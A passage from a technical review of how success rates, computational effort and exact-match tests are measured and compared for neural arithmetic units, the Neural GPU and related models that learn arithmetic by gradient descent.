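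Most of the ReLU network's training steps go to continuing runs that don't succeed. Koza's measure accounts for this by multiplying the number of runs needed by their length and choosing the length that gives the lowest total. (In genetic programming, it also multiplies by the population size.) At P = 62%, the ReLU network needs five runs, or 25 million steps at full length. Its mean and median times suggest that nearly all the successful runs passed within 200,000 steps. If so, five runs of that length would take only a million steps.

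### Computational effort for gradient descent

Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, apply Koza's measure to models trained by gradient descent, the method neural networks use to reduce error step by step. They define success as reaching a chosen accuracy, and look for the combination of learning rate (the size of each step), run length and number of runs that gives a 99% chance of success in the fewest total steps.

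They argue against average accuracy using two imaginary learners with the same mean. The first succeeds in half of its runs and does terribly in the rest, while the second is mediocre every time. By Koza's formula, the first learner needs log(0.01)/log(0.5) ≈ 6.6 runs, so seven in practice, for a 99% chance of at least one success. No number of runs is enough for the second, because it never succeeds.

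Poli and Yilmaz trained 11 models, including two neural networks, on five small classification data sets. For each pair of model and data set, they used 39 learning rates, 200 seeds and five-fold cross-validation, which makes 39,000 runs per pair and over two million in total. Each run lasted 500 steps.

One run was enough for modest accuracy targets. Close to the highest accuracy a model could reach, many short runs often took fewer total steps than one long run. On the E-coli data set, the smaller neural network reached a training accuracy of 96% in one run of about 500 steps, but reaching 99% took almost 500 runs and a total of almost 250,000 steps. This switch to many runs occurred for more than half of the pairs of data set and network when the target was training accuracy, and for more than 90% when it was validation accuracy. The best learning rates were mostly between 0.1 and 1, well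 above common defaults.

The search for these settings took 19.5 million steps per pair, far more than the training it was meant to shorten, so it saves training overall only if people reuse the results many times. The data sets and models were small, and every step used the whole training set, which is unusual for large networks. None of the tasks had an exact rule like multiplication, so the study supports the way it accounts for repeated runs more than any particular number of restarts for arithmetic units.

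### Errors in the estimated effort

We only know P from a limited number of runs, and the formula can turn a small error in P into a large error in R. The following table applies it to both ends of the Wilson interval for 100 runs, with z = 99%:

| Passes in 100 runs | Interval for P | Estimated runs needed | Range for runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% to 5.4% | 458 | 82 to 2,600 |
| 31 | 22.8% to 40.6% | 12.4 | 8.8 to 17.8 |
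| 98 | 93.0% to 99.45% | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 |

The estimated number of runs is very uncertain when the success rate is near zero. The figure of almost 500 runs for the E-coli data corresponds to a success probability of about 0.9%, or roughly two successes in 200 runs. With so few successes, the number of runs actually needed could be anywhere from about 130 to 1,700. When the success rate is near 100%, the estimate is only one or two runs, but rounding up doubles it when P falls from 99.1% to 98.9%.

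Koza's measure also tends to underestimate the true effort. *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming* (Christensen and Oppacher, 2002) found that the underestimate is 25% or more at commonly used settings, and larger with fewer runs. This is probably partly because Koza takes the minimum over many run lengths, which favours lengths where chance made the estimate of P too high.

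Fernández Barrero found that the measure's error is usually appreciable with about 50 runs, a common number in the field, and concluded that researchers should instead report the success probability or the average number of evaluations per solution. Poli and Yilmaz acknowledge the problem near 0 and 1 but keep Koza's original formula for simplicity. Fernández Barrero's advice seems right for arithmetic units, since anyone can calculate R from a published success rate and its interval.

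Success rates and computational effort both depend on counting perfect solutions, a practice that Luke and Panait (2002) criticised in *Is The Perfect The Enemy Of The Good?* An algorithm that finds few perfect solutions may still produce good ones on average, and the reverse can also happen. Lecture slides from Monash University call the first kind a "good approximiser" and the second a "Murphy" algorithm.

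Whether to count only perfect solutions depends on the purpose. If a nearly perfect solution is almost as useful as a perfect one, counting only perfect solutions discards most of the information. Counting them makes more sense when the question is whether a network has learned to multiply. Publishing the errors of all runs alongside the success rate would serve both purposes.

### Recognising a successful run

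Moshe Sipper, who works on evolutionary algorithms, imagined two versions of a paper about evolving robotic pigs that fly. In one, 853 of 1,000 runs produce a flying pig, and in the other only one run does. He expected most referees to distrust the second, even though one flying pig may be all anybody needs and it is easy to tell which run produced it.

A user who does not know the rule cannot apply the success criterion to tell which of the 13 paired NACs have learned to multiply. Picking one at random gives a 31% chance of an exact solution, the same as training only once.

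The validation error helps distinguish exact multiplication from a close approximation if the data contain no noise. For products of numbers between 1.1 and 1.2, the best linear rule has an MSE of only 0.0000007, but this is still about 1,000 times the MSE of a nearly perfect multiplier. With measured data, random errors of only 0.01 in the targets would add about 0.0001 to both MSEs and hide the difference.

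Choosing the best of many runs by validation error also favours lucky ones. One of Poli and Yilmaz's data sets has 150 iris flowers, with 30 in each validation set. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of classifying all 30 correctly. Poli and Yilmaz call the highest validation accuracy that any run reaches, often only after hundreds of attempts, the "cherry-picking limit". They suggest that the highest accuracy a single run reliably achieves is more realistic.

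A user can get some evidence from the weights without knowing any correct answers. If the weights are all close to whole numbers, the user can read off the rule and judge whether it makes sense. But this check would reject most of the NACs that had learned addition exactly.

Another option is to compare the outputs of several runs on inputs outside the training range. Exact solutions agree there, while failed runs often will not. Agreement doesn't prove success, though, because linear networks trained on products would all tend towards the same best linear rule and give the same wrong answers. Comparing their outputs with even one known answer outside the range could reveal the error. For 6 × 6, the linear rule fitted to inputs between 1 and 2 returns 15.75 instead of 36.

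## What success rates show when architectures are compared

Madsen and Johansen compared architectures on the simple function task in two studies. The first, from 2019, used 4,800 runs to test the NALU, its two NACs and plain linear layers. The second, from 2020, used 19,150 runs and covered 11 models, including the new NAU and NMU. Each main result comes from 100 seeds, and each run lasted 5 million steps.

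### Results on the simple function task

These are the success rates for seven of the 11 models:

| Network | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Square | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | 100% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two ReLU layers | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two adding NACs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding and multiplying NAC | 0% | 0% | 31% | 0% | 77% | 7% |
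| Two NALUs | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Two NAUs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NAU and NMU | 0% | 56% | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gap between 98% and 31% on multiplication is far too large to be due to chance. But the 2020 figures for the older units match the 2019 figures to the last digit, so they probably come from the same runs or seeds, which would mean the 2020 study is not an independent check on the 2019 one.

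Many of the zero success rates only mean that no choice of weights lets the network solve the task. Linear layers can only form weighted sums, so they can't multiply. The NAU and NMU network can't solve addition because the two slices overlap. The sum a + b counts the shared inputs twice, so they need a weight of 2, but the NAU's weights stop at 1 and the NMU can't compensate. In a − b the shared inputs cancel, so the first layer can do the whole subtraction with weights of 1, 0 and −1, and the NMU only has to pass on the result. Mistry and colleagues call the 56% success rate on subtraction surprising, but they describe the network as two NMUs in a row.

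Only the multiplying NAC and the NALU have weights that divide, so the finding that no model learned division is informative only for these two. Neither passed in any of its 100 runs, which puts the true success rate of each below about 4%.

The 2020 study also tested two modified multiplying NACs whose weights stay between 0 and 1, so they can multiply but not divide. One limits its weights with a sigmoid function and passed on multiplication in all 100 runs. The other clips its weights and uses the NMU's penalty, and it passed in 93. Most of the NMU's lead over the original NAC therefore seems to come from removing division, at least in a network this small, rather than from the NMU's new formula.

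The ranking of two units can also change with the task. On the miniature task with four inputs, Madsen and Johansen report success rates of 94% for the NMU, 26% for the NALU and 13% for the multiplying NAC. On the full task, the multiplying NAC has a higher success rate than the NALU, 31% to 0%.

### Whether linear layers fail to learn subtraction

The 7% success rate on subtraction is surprising, because a linear network that adds the two sums would subtract them if one second-layer weight had the opposite sign.

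With the signs from the 2020 paper, however, the threshold is over a thousand times lower for subtraction (0.000000014) than for addition (0.000016). We can translate these thresholds into errors in the weights. Multiply the weights along each path through the network to get one total weight per input, and suppose that each of the 100 totals has an independent random error of typical size s. On inputs from 2 to 6, the MSE is then about

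100 × 17.33 × s² = 1,733 s²

A network passes only if s is below about 0.0001 for addition and below about 0.000003 for subtraction. A network whose totals are all off by about 0.00001 would pass on addition but fail on subtraction, even though its weights are equally accurate for both.

A tight threshold can't be the whole explanation, because two adding NACs passed the same subtraction test in all 100 runs, half of them within 9,000 steps, without a penalty to push their weights towards whole numbers. Adam, the training method, may be one reason. It divides each step by the recent size of the training signal, so its steps need not shrink near the solution. The NAC's tanh and sigmoid functions turn each step into a smaller change in the weight, which would help it settle more precisely.

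The errors of the 93 failed runs would show which explanation is right, but the published tables omit them. If most of these errors are just above the threshold, the linear layers learned to subtract but were slightly imprecise. The 7% success rate alone shows that the layers rarely reach this precision, but it is weak evidence that they have not learned the logic.

### More hidden outputs

Madsen and Johansen also tried first layers with more than the two outputs the task requires, because networks in practice usually have more than they need. With 50 seeds per setting, the NMU handled many more outputs than any version of the multiplying NAC, including the two versions that cannot divide.

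They explain this by the outputs at the start of training. The NMU's weights start at 1/2 on average. If its inputs average zero, each factor averages 1/2, and with H inputs the output averages

(1/2)^H

which is about 0.001 for ten inputs. That is small but stable. The multiplying NAC's average output is always above 1 by their approximation, and its variance explodes when its inputs average zero, so it has no good starting weights.

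The penalty also matters more in larger networks. The NMU learned to multiply without it when there were two hidden outputs, but failed as soon as there were more. This is because even a small error in a weight that should be 0 can change the answer a lot. If the unneeded output is 100 and its weight is 0.01, the NMU multiplies the answer by 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 = 1.99 instead of 1.

### The gate experiment

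A NALU has to learn whether to add or multiply, as well as find the right weights. To study this choice, Madsen and Johansen used an adding layer first and a gated unit only in the second layer. They tried three gated units: a NALU whose two NACs share their weights, a NALU whose NACs have separate weights, and a new unit with a gate between an NAU and an NMU. They ran each unit 100 times on each operation.

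| Gated unit | Multiplication | Addition | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NALU, shared weights | 24% | 34% | 58% |
| NALU, separate weights | 22% | 51% | 73% |
| NAU and NMU with a gate | 62% | 37% | 99% |

They concluded from a plot of the final gate values that the gate's choice was mostly random and had little to do with the task. The success rates fit this conclusion. If the gate settles on multiplication with probability q regardless of the task, the success rate is at most q on multiplication and at most 1 − q on addition, so the two rates add up to at most 100%. The sum could reach 200% if the gate always matched the task. The last unit's rates add up to 99%, as we would expect if its gate settles on multiplication in about 62% of runs and the chosen half then nearly always learns its operation.

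Random choices become a serious problem in networks with several gates. If each of ten gates has an independent 62% chance of being right, all ten are right in only about 0.8% of runs (0.62¹⁰).

The gated NAU/NMU unit failed on both operations in the main experiments, where both layers used it. The NMU in the first layer receives the 100 raw inputs, which lie between 1 and 2, so their mean is not zero. With initial weights of 0.5, each factor in the NMU's product starts at about 1.25, so the product starts at about 1.25¹⁰⁰, or 5 billion. The same unit thus has a success rate of 62% or 0% on multiplication, depending on its position in the network.

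### A benchmark for single units

The two-input benchmark of Mistry and colleagues leaves out input selection and the second layer. They trained each unit on nine ranges, with 25 seeds per range and 50,000 steps per run.

Besides the units above, they tested the improved NALU (iNALU), the neural power unit (NPU) of Heim and colleagues and its simplified version, the RealNPU. They also included the G-NALU, which replaces the number e in the NALU's formulas with the golden ratio. Averaging their results over the nine ranges gives these success rates, each for 225 runs:

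| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding NAC | 45% | 29% | – | – |
| NAU | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Multiplying NAC | – | – | 20% | 5% |
| NMU | – | – | 94% | – |
| NPU | – | – | 29% | 23% |
| RealNPU | – | – | 26% | 38% |
| NALU | 46% | 14% | 24% | 0% |
| iNALU | 100% | 88% | 66% | 36% |
| G-NALU | 5% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

Success rates differ widely between input ranges, which the averages don't show. The iNALU learned division in every run on three ranges of positive numbers, in 20% of runs on inputs from 10 to 20, and in none on the five ranges with negative numbers. The multiplying NAC learned multiplication in 88% of runs on inputs from 10 to 20 or from −20 to −10, and never on the other seven ranges.

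Short training explains some of the failures. When the multiplying NAC passed on multiplication, it took about 45,000 of its 50,000 steps on average, so other runs may have been close to passing when training stopped. With inputs from 1 to 2, it passed in none of its 25 runs, but in the much harder 100-input task, the pair of NACs passed in 31% of runs with inputs from the same range when trained for 100 times as many steps.

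Other failures look permanent. The NMU passed in only 68% of runs on inputs from −1.2 to −1.1. For a typical input of −1.15, its factor is

−1.15w + 1 − w = 1 − 2.15w

which falls from 1 at w = 0 to −1.15 at w = 1 and crosses zero at about w = 0.47. Two weights of 1 give the correct product, about 1.32. If both weights start below 0.47, however, both factors are positive and their product is too small. Training then raises the product by lowering the weights until they reach 0, where the output is 1 and the weights can go no lower.

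The crossing point is 0.4 for inputs near −1.5 and 0.06 for inputs near −15. The weights start at about 0.5, so fewer runs start on the wrong side. The success rates on these ranges are 80% and 100%, which supports the explanation.

### What irrelevant inputs broke

Only the NAU, on addition and subtraction, and the iNALU, on addition, passed in all 225 runs. Mistry and colleagues made the task harder for these two units by adding inputs that they should ignore. With eight such inputs, the iNALU failed to learn addition on several ranges and did reasonably well only on ranges with larger numbers. The NAU failed on addition with eight such inputs and on subtraction with 98, both times on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1.

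This helps explain why no model learned the full multiplication task from inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. The difficulty is more likely to be in the first layer, which has to select the right inputs, than in the multiplication itself. A single NMU given two inputs from this range learned to multiply them in all 25 runs.

Mistry and colleagues suggest that narrow ranges near 1 are hard to train on. A short calculation shows why. Suppose n inputs have mean μ and variance σ². For a linear unit, the training signal for changing all the weights together is proportional to nμ² + σ². The signal for moving weight from one input to another is proportional only to σ². Their ratio is

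nμ²/σ² + 1

and a large ratio means that training quickly fits the total and only slowly learns which inputs belong in it.

| Training range | Ratio for ten inputs |
|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 271 |
| 1 to 2 | 271 |
| 10 to 20 | 271 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 15,871 |

So the width of the range is not what matters. Inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are as easy to tell apart, relative to their size, as inputs from 1 to 2. The NAU's training times follow the same order. It learned to subtract two inputs in about 4,000 steps on the range from −2 to 2, in about 6,000 on the three ranges with a ratio of 271, and in 16,000 on the range from 1.1 to 1.2. (With two inputs the ratios are smaller, but their order is the same.)

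Division remained difficult after this benchmark. The follow-up paper *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) proposes two new division units and modifies the RealNPU, but still describes learning division robustly as a challenge, even for two numbers.

### Why rates from different papers cannot be set side by side

The three published versions of the 100-input task add up different slices of the list, and Mistry and colleagues also list these differences:

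| | Madsen and Johansen | Heim and colleagues | Schlör and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outputs | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Steps per run | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Seeds | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 for addition, 0.005 otherwise | 0.001 |
| Training range for multiplication | 1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 |

The number of training steps alone can reverse a result. In Madsen and Johansen's experiments, half of the successful NMU runs took more than 1.4 million steps, because the penalty starts only after a million. If they had stopped after 50,000 or 100,000 steps, the NMU's success rate would have been close to 0% instead of 98%. Someone using shorter runs would start the penalty sooner, but the result would then describe a different training procedure.

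The hidden size also matters, since with 100 hidden outputs the second layer must ignore 98 of them. With so many differences, the papers' disagreement is not surprising. According to Mistry and colleagues, Schlör and colleagues found the iNALU far better than the NALU, while Heim and colleagues found it only slightly better.

### The Domain Mixed Unit

In 2025, Curry tested the Domain Mixed Unit (DMU) on the single-unit benchmark and reported a 100% success rate on all four operations. With nine ranges per operation and 25 seeds per range, that is 900 runs without a failure. If the reported result is correct, the DMU is the first unit to solve division on every range.

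The DMU calculates two results and mixes them. For inputs of 2.5 and 1.3, its linear path adds the numbers and gets 3.8. Its logarithmic path adds their logarithms, which gives the product, 3.25. A gate with two values sets how much each path contributes. A second version subtracts instead of adding in both paths, which gives 2.5 − 1.3 = 1.2 and 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.92.

A part called the operand selector determines which inputs take part and with what sign. In the benchmark, Curry froze it at the correct values, 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication and 1 and −1 for subtraction and division. Training therefore only had to choose between two operations. We can compare this with the other units by counting the combinations of whole-number weights and gate settings available to them with two inputs:

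| Unit | Combinations |
|---|---|
| NALU | 18 |
| NAU | 9 |
| NMU | 4 |
| DMU with a frozen selector | 2 |

With only two candidate operations, one example is enough to identify the right one without training. If the inputs are 2.5 and 1.3 and the target is 3.25, the operation must be multiplication.

The result is still of some interest because the gate reliably settled on the correct operation, unlike the gates in Madsen and Johansen's experiment. The frozen selector probably made this much easier. Curry says the DMU converges far less reliably when the selector is also trained, but gives no success rates for that case.

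Curry trained the DMU at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of the benchmark's default of 0.001, and took the other units' results from Mistry and colleagues. Most of those units had trained at 0.001, and the two NACs often needed nearly all of their 50,000 steps to pass, so a higher learning rate might have helped them too. The DMU also needed a special gate setting to learn multiplication on the range from −0.2 to −0.1, where training otherwise got stuck at a mixture of 20% linear and 80% logarithmic.

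Curry reports that the DMU behaves the same for every seed, so the 900 runs are closer to 36 separate tests, one for each operation and range, than to 900. The usual confidence interval for 900 passes in 900 runs has a lower bound of 99.6%, but it assumes the runs are independent.

**Thresholds.** Mistry and colleagues use one threshold for all units, whereas Curry calculated new ones by shifting the DMU's own gate values. The published table labels the ranges "pos", "p11", "n20" and so on without defining them. There are nine labels for nine ranges, and "pos" most likely means training on 1 to 2. These are some of the thresholds for multiplication, in billionths, if we read the labels this way:

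| Label | Probable training range | DMU threshold | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p01 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.3 | 0.88 |
| p11 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1,390 | 89 |
| pos | 1 to 2 | 2,040 | 120 |
| neg | −2 to −1 | 23,500 | 120 |
| p20 | 10 to 20 | 66,700,000 | 350,000 |

On the range from 1 to 2, the DMU's threshold is 17 times the common threshold. If "pos" and "p11" were swapped, it would still be nearly 12 times as high. On the range from −2 to −1, it is almost 200 times as high.

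We can check whether this matters, because Curry also gives the DMU's mean error for each operation. If every run had met the common thresholds, the mean error could not exceed the average of those thresholds over the nine ranges. In billionths, the figures are

| Operation | Average common threshold | DMU mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 85 | 3,300 |
| Subtraction | 85 | 1,500 |
| Multiplication | 77,000 | 14,000 |
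| Division | 0.8 | 73 |

If the errors are MSEs, like the thresholds, some runs must have missed the common threshold for addition, subtraction and division. For multiplication, the averages do not show whether any runs missed it. The DMU might still reach the common thresholds with more training, especially if Curry recorded the errors when each run first passed. But the published results do not show a 100% success rate by the standard used for the other units.

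The linear path in the printed formula uses the absolute values of the inputs, so it would calculate −2 + (−3) as 5. A unit like that could not pass on addition with negative inputs, so the program that produced the results probably differs from the formula. The public code is therefore a better starting point for repeating the comparison.

### Recent work beyond arithmetic units

Several 2026 papers report success rates for related models that must find exact formulas or programs by gradient descent. These papers show even more clearly how much the success rate depends on the information a model starts with.

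*All elementary functions from a single binary operator* (2026) builds formulas from a single operation,

eml(a, b) = eᵃ − ln b

by feeding the results of some copies into others. For example, eml(x, 1) is eˣ, and three nested copies give the logarithm:

eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)) = ln x

In over 1,000 runs from random starting weights, training recovered the exact formula in every run at depth 2, in about 25% of runs at depths 3 and 4, and in less than 1% at depth 5. When training started from the correct weights plus random noise, it recovered the formula in every run, even at depths 5 and 6. The low rate at depth 5 therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the solution from random weights, since the solution exists and is stable once training gets near it.

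The choice of target formulas can favour one architecture over another. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) studies this for trees built from the same operation. The training signal at a weight is the product of the slopes along the path to the output. The slope is eᵃ for the left input and −1/b for the right, so a variable that passes through more left inputs should usually receive a stronger signal. The average success rate over a set of formulas therefore depends on how many of the formulas suit the tree.

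*Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) tests an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that a training signal can pass through. The task was to recover the operators in short target programs, with 20 restarts per target. Training succeeded in 26 restarts, or 10.8% of the total, about five times the rate of random search. The paper treats only this overall rate as well estimated. For a single target, two successes in 20 restarts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. The paper also compares the method with trying every combination of operators, which would have been a useful baseline for the frozen DMU.

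*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) compares its models with the Neural GPU, an earlier network that learned binary addition and multiplication from examples. It tried each of its training schedules with only one seed, and it states that this does not establish greater robustness across seeds than the Neural GPU. Its models and the Neural GPU also used different training data and methods.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

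A common threshold is the easiest condition to meet because it only requires everyone to use the same formula and test range. Researchers who prefer a different threshold can report the success rate at both.

Architectures trained for the same number of steps may still get different numbers of attempts at the task. The iNALU, for example, draws new starting weights when its error stops improving, so one run can contain several attempts. Four attempts would raise a 31% success rate to 77%. The comparison is fair only if all the attempts together fit into the same 50,000 steps and the other units can also restart. Otherwise it measures the effect of restarting as well as the design of the unit.

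Tuning tends to favour whichever unit is new. Madsen and Johansen tried several penalty strengths for the NAU and NMU and timed the penalty to suit how fast these units learn, while the original NACs ran with default settings. In the benchmark for single units, the NPU uses different penalties for multiplication and division.

Trying many settings can also inflate a success rate by chance. If someone tries 20 settings with 20 runs each, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%, the chance that at least one setting succeeds in 14 or more runs is about 70%. Every unit should therefore get the same number of trial settings, and the final rates should come from seeds that weren't used to choose the settings.

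Built-in knowledge is the hardest condition to equalise, since every arithmetic unit has some. An NMU is built to multiply, and nobody would want to remove that. Researchers can still state which parts each unit had to learn and give the other units the same help. The closest comparison to the frozen DMU would be a NALU with both weights fixed at 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and only its gate left to train. Curry does not report that experiment.

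## Exact-match tests on digits and symbols, and the inputs they miss

Arithmetic units return real numbers, so a test of them needs a threshold to separate rounding error from a wrong rule. Many other networks write their answers in digits or other symbols, which can be checked for an exact match without a threshold. For example, an answer to 289 + 173 is correct only if it is 462. The test still covers only a limited number of inputs, and the network may fail on others.

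### Exact match

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every digit or symbol is right. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) applies this score to small language models that write the sum above as 0462. It also scores the upper and lower digits separately. These partial scores help locate a mistake but don't count towards an exact match.

An exact-match test still needs a rule for which part of the output counts as the answer. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, removed the commas from each reply and marked it correct if any string of digits in it equalled the correct sum. If the sum is 1234, this rule accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234". Studies with different rules could report different accuracies for the same replies.

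Symbols are often read from real numbers too. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained neural cellular automata to add binary numbers. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which updates each cell based only on its neighbourhood. In the neural version, a small network learns the rule. Each bit of the answer occupies a disc of cells, and the bit is 1 if the disc's average value is positive. Averages of 0.01 and 0.99 therefore both count as 1, although the first is much closer to flipping.

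### How much a perfect score rules out

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer with probability q on each random test input. It answers n inputs without a mistake with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Test answers, all right | Upper limit on the error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
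| 200 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

(These limits are slightly lower than the upper ends of the Wilson intervals for the same counts, because they leave the whole 5% on one side.)

An exact solution has an error rate of zero, and testing a sample of inputs cannot establish that. For example, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) pairs of 100-bit numbers. A network that adds these pairs with an error rate of 0.0003% would get about 5 × 10⁵⁴ of the sums wrong.

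The limits also apply only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. If a network fails on a kind of input that random selection rarely produces, its error rate on random inputs may be tiny, but a user who often needs that kind of input will still get wrong answers.

### Long carries in random sums

For some inputs to binary addition, changing one bit changes every bit of the answer. For example, 0111 + 0000 is 0111, but 0111 + 0001 is 1000, because the carry from the last column runs through all the others.

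When we add two random binary numbers, each column is one of three types:

- two 1s (probability 1/4), which produce a carry whether or not one arrives from the right
- a 1 and a 0 (probability 1/2), which pass on a carry if one arrives
- two 0s (probability 1/4), which stop any carry

*Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) defines a carry-propagation chain as a column with two 1s followed, to its left, by columns with exactly one 1. The binary sum 0101 + 1111 therefore has two chains of two columns each, although all four columns produce a carry. The third column from the right contains two 1s, so it produces a carry whatever the columns to its right contain. A network has to move information across many columns only when a single unbroken chain spans them.

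In a sum of two n-bit numbers, a chain that carries along at least k further places can start in n − k columns. The expected number of such chains is

(n − k) · (1/4) · (1/2)ᵏ

For 100-bit numbers and 30 further places, this is 70 × 0.25 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002 per sum.

| Further places | Expected number per 100-bit sum | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.022 | 46 sums |
| 20 | 0.000019 | 52,000 sums |
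| 30 | 0.000000016 | 61 million sums |
| 40 | 0.00000000001 | 73 billion sums |

An adder whose only fault is that it loses every carry after 20 further places would get about one random sum in 106,000 wrong, so it would have a 91% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 test sums. The failure could be common in practice, because computers usually store −1 as a row of 1s, and adding 1 to it sends a carry through every column.

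### The Neural GPU

The best-known example of this problem is the Neural GPU, an architecture designed to learn algorithms from examples (Kaiser and Sutskever, *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, 2015). It writes the input into a grid of real numbers and applies the same small operation to the whole grid once for every input symbol. Longer inputs therefore get more computation steps without needing more weights.

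Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. It got every bit of every answer right. On addition, a network with a stack for memory got 88% of answers fully right at 100 bits and none at 200. An LSTM with attention, a standard design at the time, got 73% fully right at 25 bits and none at 100.

Each result came from a search over 729 runs, which combined three values for each of six settings and used a different seed every time. Many runs could handle numbers of 40 or 200 bits, but usually only a few made no errors at 2,000 bits. Because the runs differed in both settings and seeds, the share that passed is not a success rate for any one combination of settings.

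In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) measured how much the network's results depended on the random seed. They trained each version of the network from about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted the runs that got more than 99% of long test inputs fully right. The share was 41% for a small network and 53% for two larger ones. This is a success rate with a 99% threshold, though the paper doesn't call it that, and it came three years before Madsen and Johansen's.

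Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, helped the small network only in training. It raised the share of runs with under 1% error on the training data from 70% to 85%, but lowered that share on the long test inputs from 41% to 26%.

Models that correctly solved more than 99% of sums of long random numbers typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. The training numbers had only 20 digits, so no training example could contain a longer carry. After Price and colleagues included sums with long carries in the training data, the models usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

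In decimal addition, a column passes on a carry only if its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Long carries are therefore even rarer than in binary, and most models became unreliable after six digits. To see whether some seeds did better, Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each model began getting more than half of the sums wrong. That length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the models and at least 33 for 5.5%. The best model reached 112.

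So the runs again fell into two groups, but even the better group had not learned to carry over any distance. Price and colleagues estimated that finding a model that carries over 1,000 digits would take about 200 million runs. (The shares they print suggest a few million, which would hardly be more practical.)

A multiplication model with less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers and on products that needed long carries. One model multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but returned a long string of wrong digits when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded this way. If all digits are equally likely, two random 100-digit strings both start with 99 zeros with probability 10⁻¹⁹⁸, so a random test will almost certainly never include this case.

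Models from different seeds failed on different padded numbers, so averaging the outputs of several models removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, where all the models failed.

Later work made success much less dependent on the seed. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017) reports that all of its trained models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, which is a 100% success rate under the 99% accuracy criterion. But the earlier adders had also met that criterion, so meeting it does not show that the new models could handle long carries.

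### Different models have different hard inputs

A set of long carries would have exposed the Neural GPU's errors, but it would not catch every faulty adder, because other models fail on other inputs.

Bie and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other language models available in 2025 on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. A common mistake was to carry from a column that adds up to 9, or not to carry from one that adds up to 10. They call these close carries.

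In a random sum, a column has a 19% chance of being a close carry, meaning that it adds up to 9 or 10 including any carry from the right. A 100-digit sum therefore contains about 19 close carries. If a model misjudges each one independently with probability p, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 19, this is 83%. The errors that Bie and colleagues observed largely fit this formula. A modest random test would reveal this weakness, but it would take an enormous one to reveal a Neural GPU's failure on long carries.

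The choice of number lengths can also bias an exact-match test. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Testing it only at 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate its accuracy at lengths that aren't multiples of three.

Extreme inputs, such as zeros, rows of 9s and numbers with many leading zeros, are sensible first tests for any model. For example, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) added numbers made of one repeated digit to its random tests. Sorting the errors from a large random test can suggest further groups of inputs to test, as it did for Bie and colleagues, but only if the random test produces some errors.

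### Testing every input

When the inputs are short enough, we can test all of them. Zhechev and Walas trained 4-bit and 8-bit adders from ten seeds each, and with a suitable layout of the input bits on the grid, every model reached 100% on random inputs. They then retrained some models with the same code and tested them on every possible pair of numbers.

| Adder | Possible pairs | Models tested | Models with no errors | Errors in the others |
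|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 256 | 13 | 11 | 1 each |
| 8-bit | 65,536 | 2 | 0 | 6 and 7 |

The 8-bit adder passed the random test on all ten seeds, but neither of the two models tested on all 65,536 input pairs was exact. A model that gets seven of those pairs wrong has a 90% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random sums and still has a 34% chance on 10,000.

Each cell randomly skips about half of its updates, at least during training. If it also does so during testing, a pair that passes this test once could fail it the next time.

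The test result also depends on the step at which the answer is read. In training, the adders ran for 64 to 128 steps. When Zhechev and Walas ran four models for longer, three had lost most of their correct sums by step 256.

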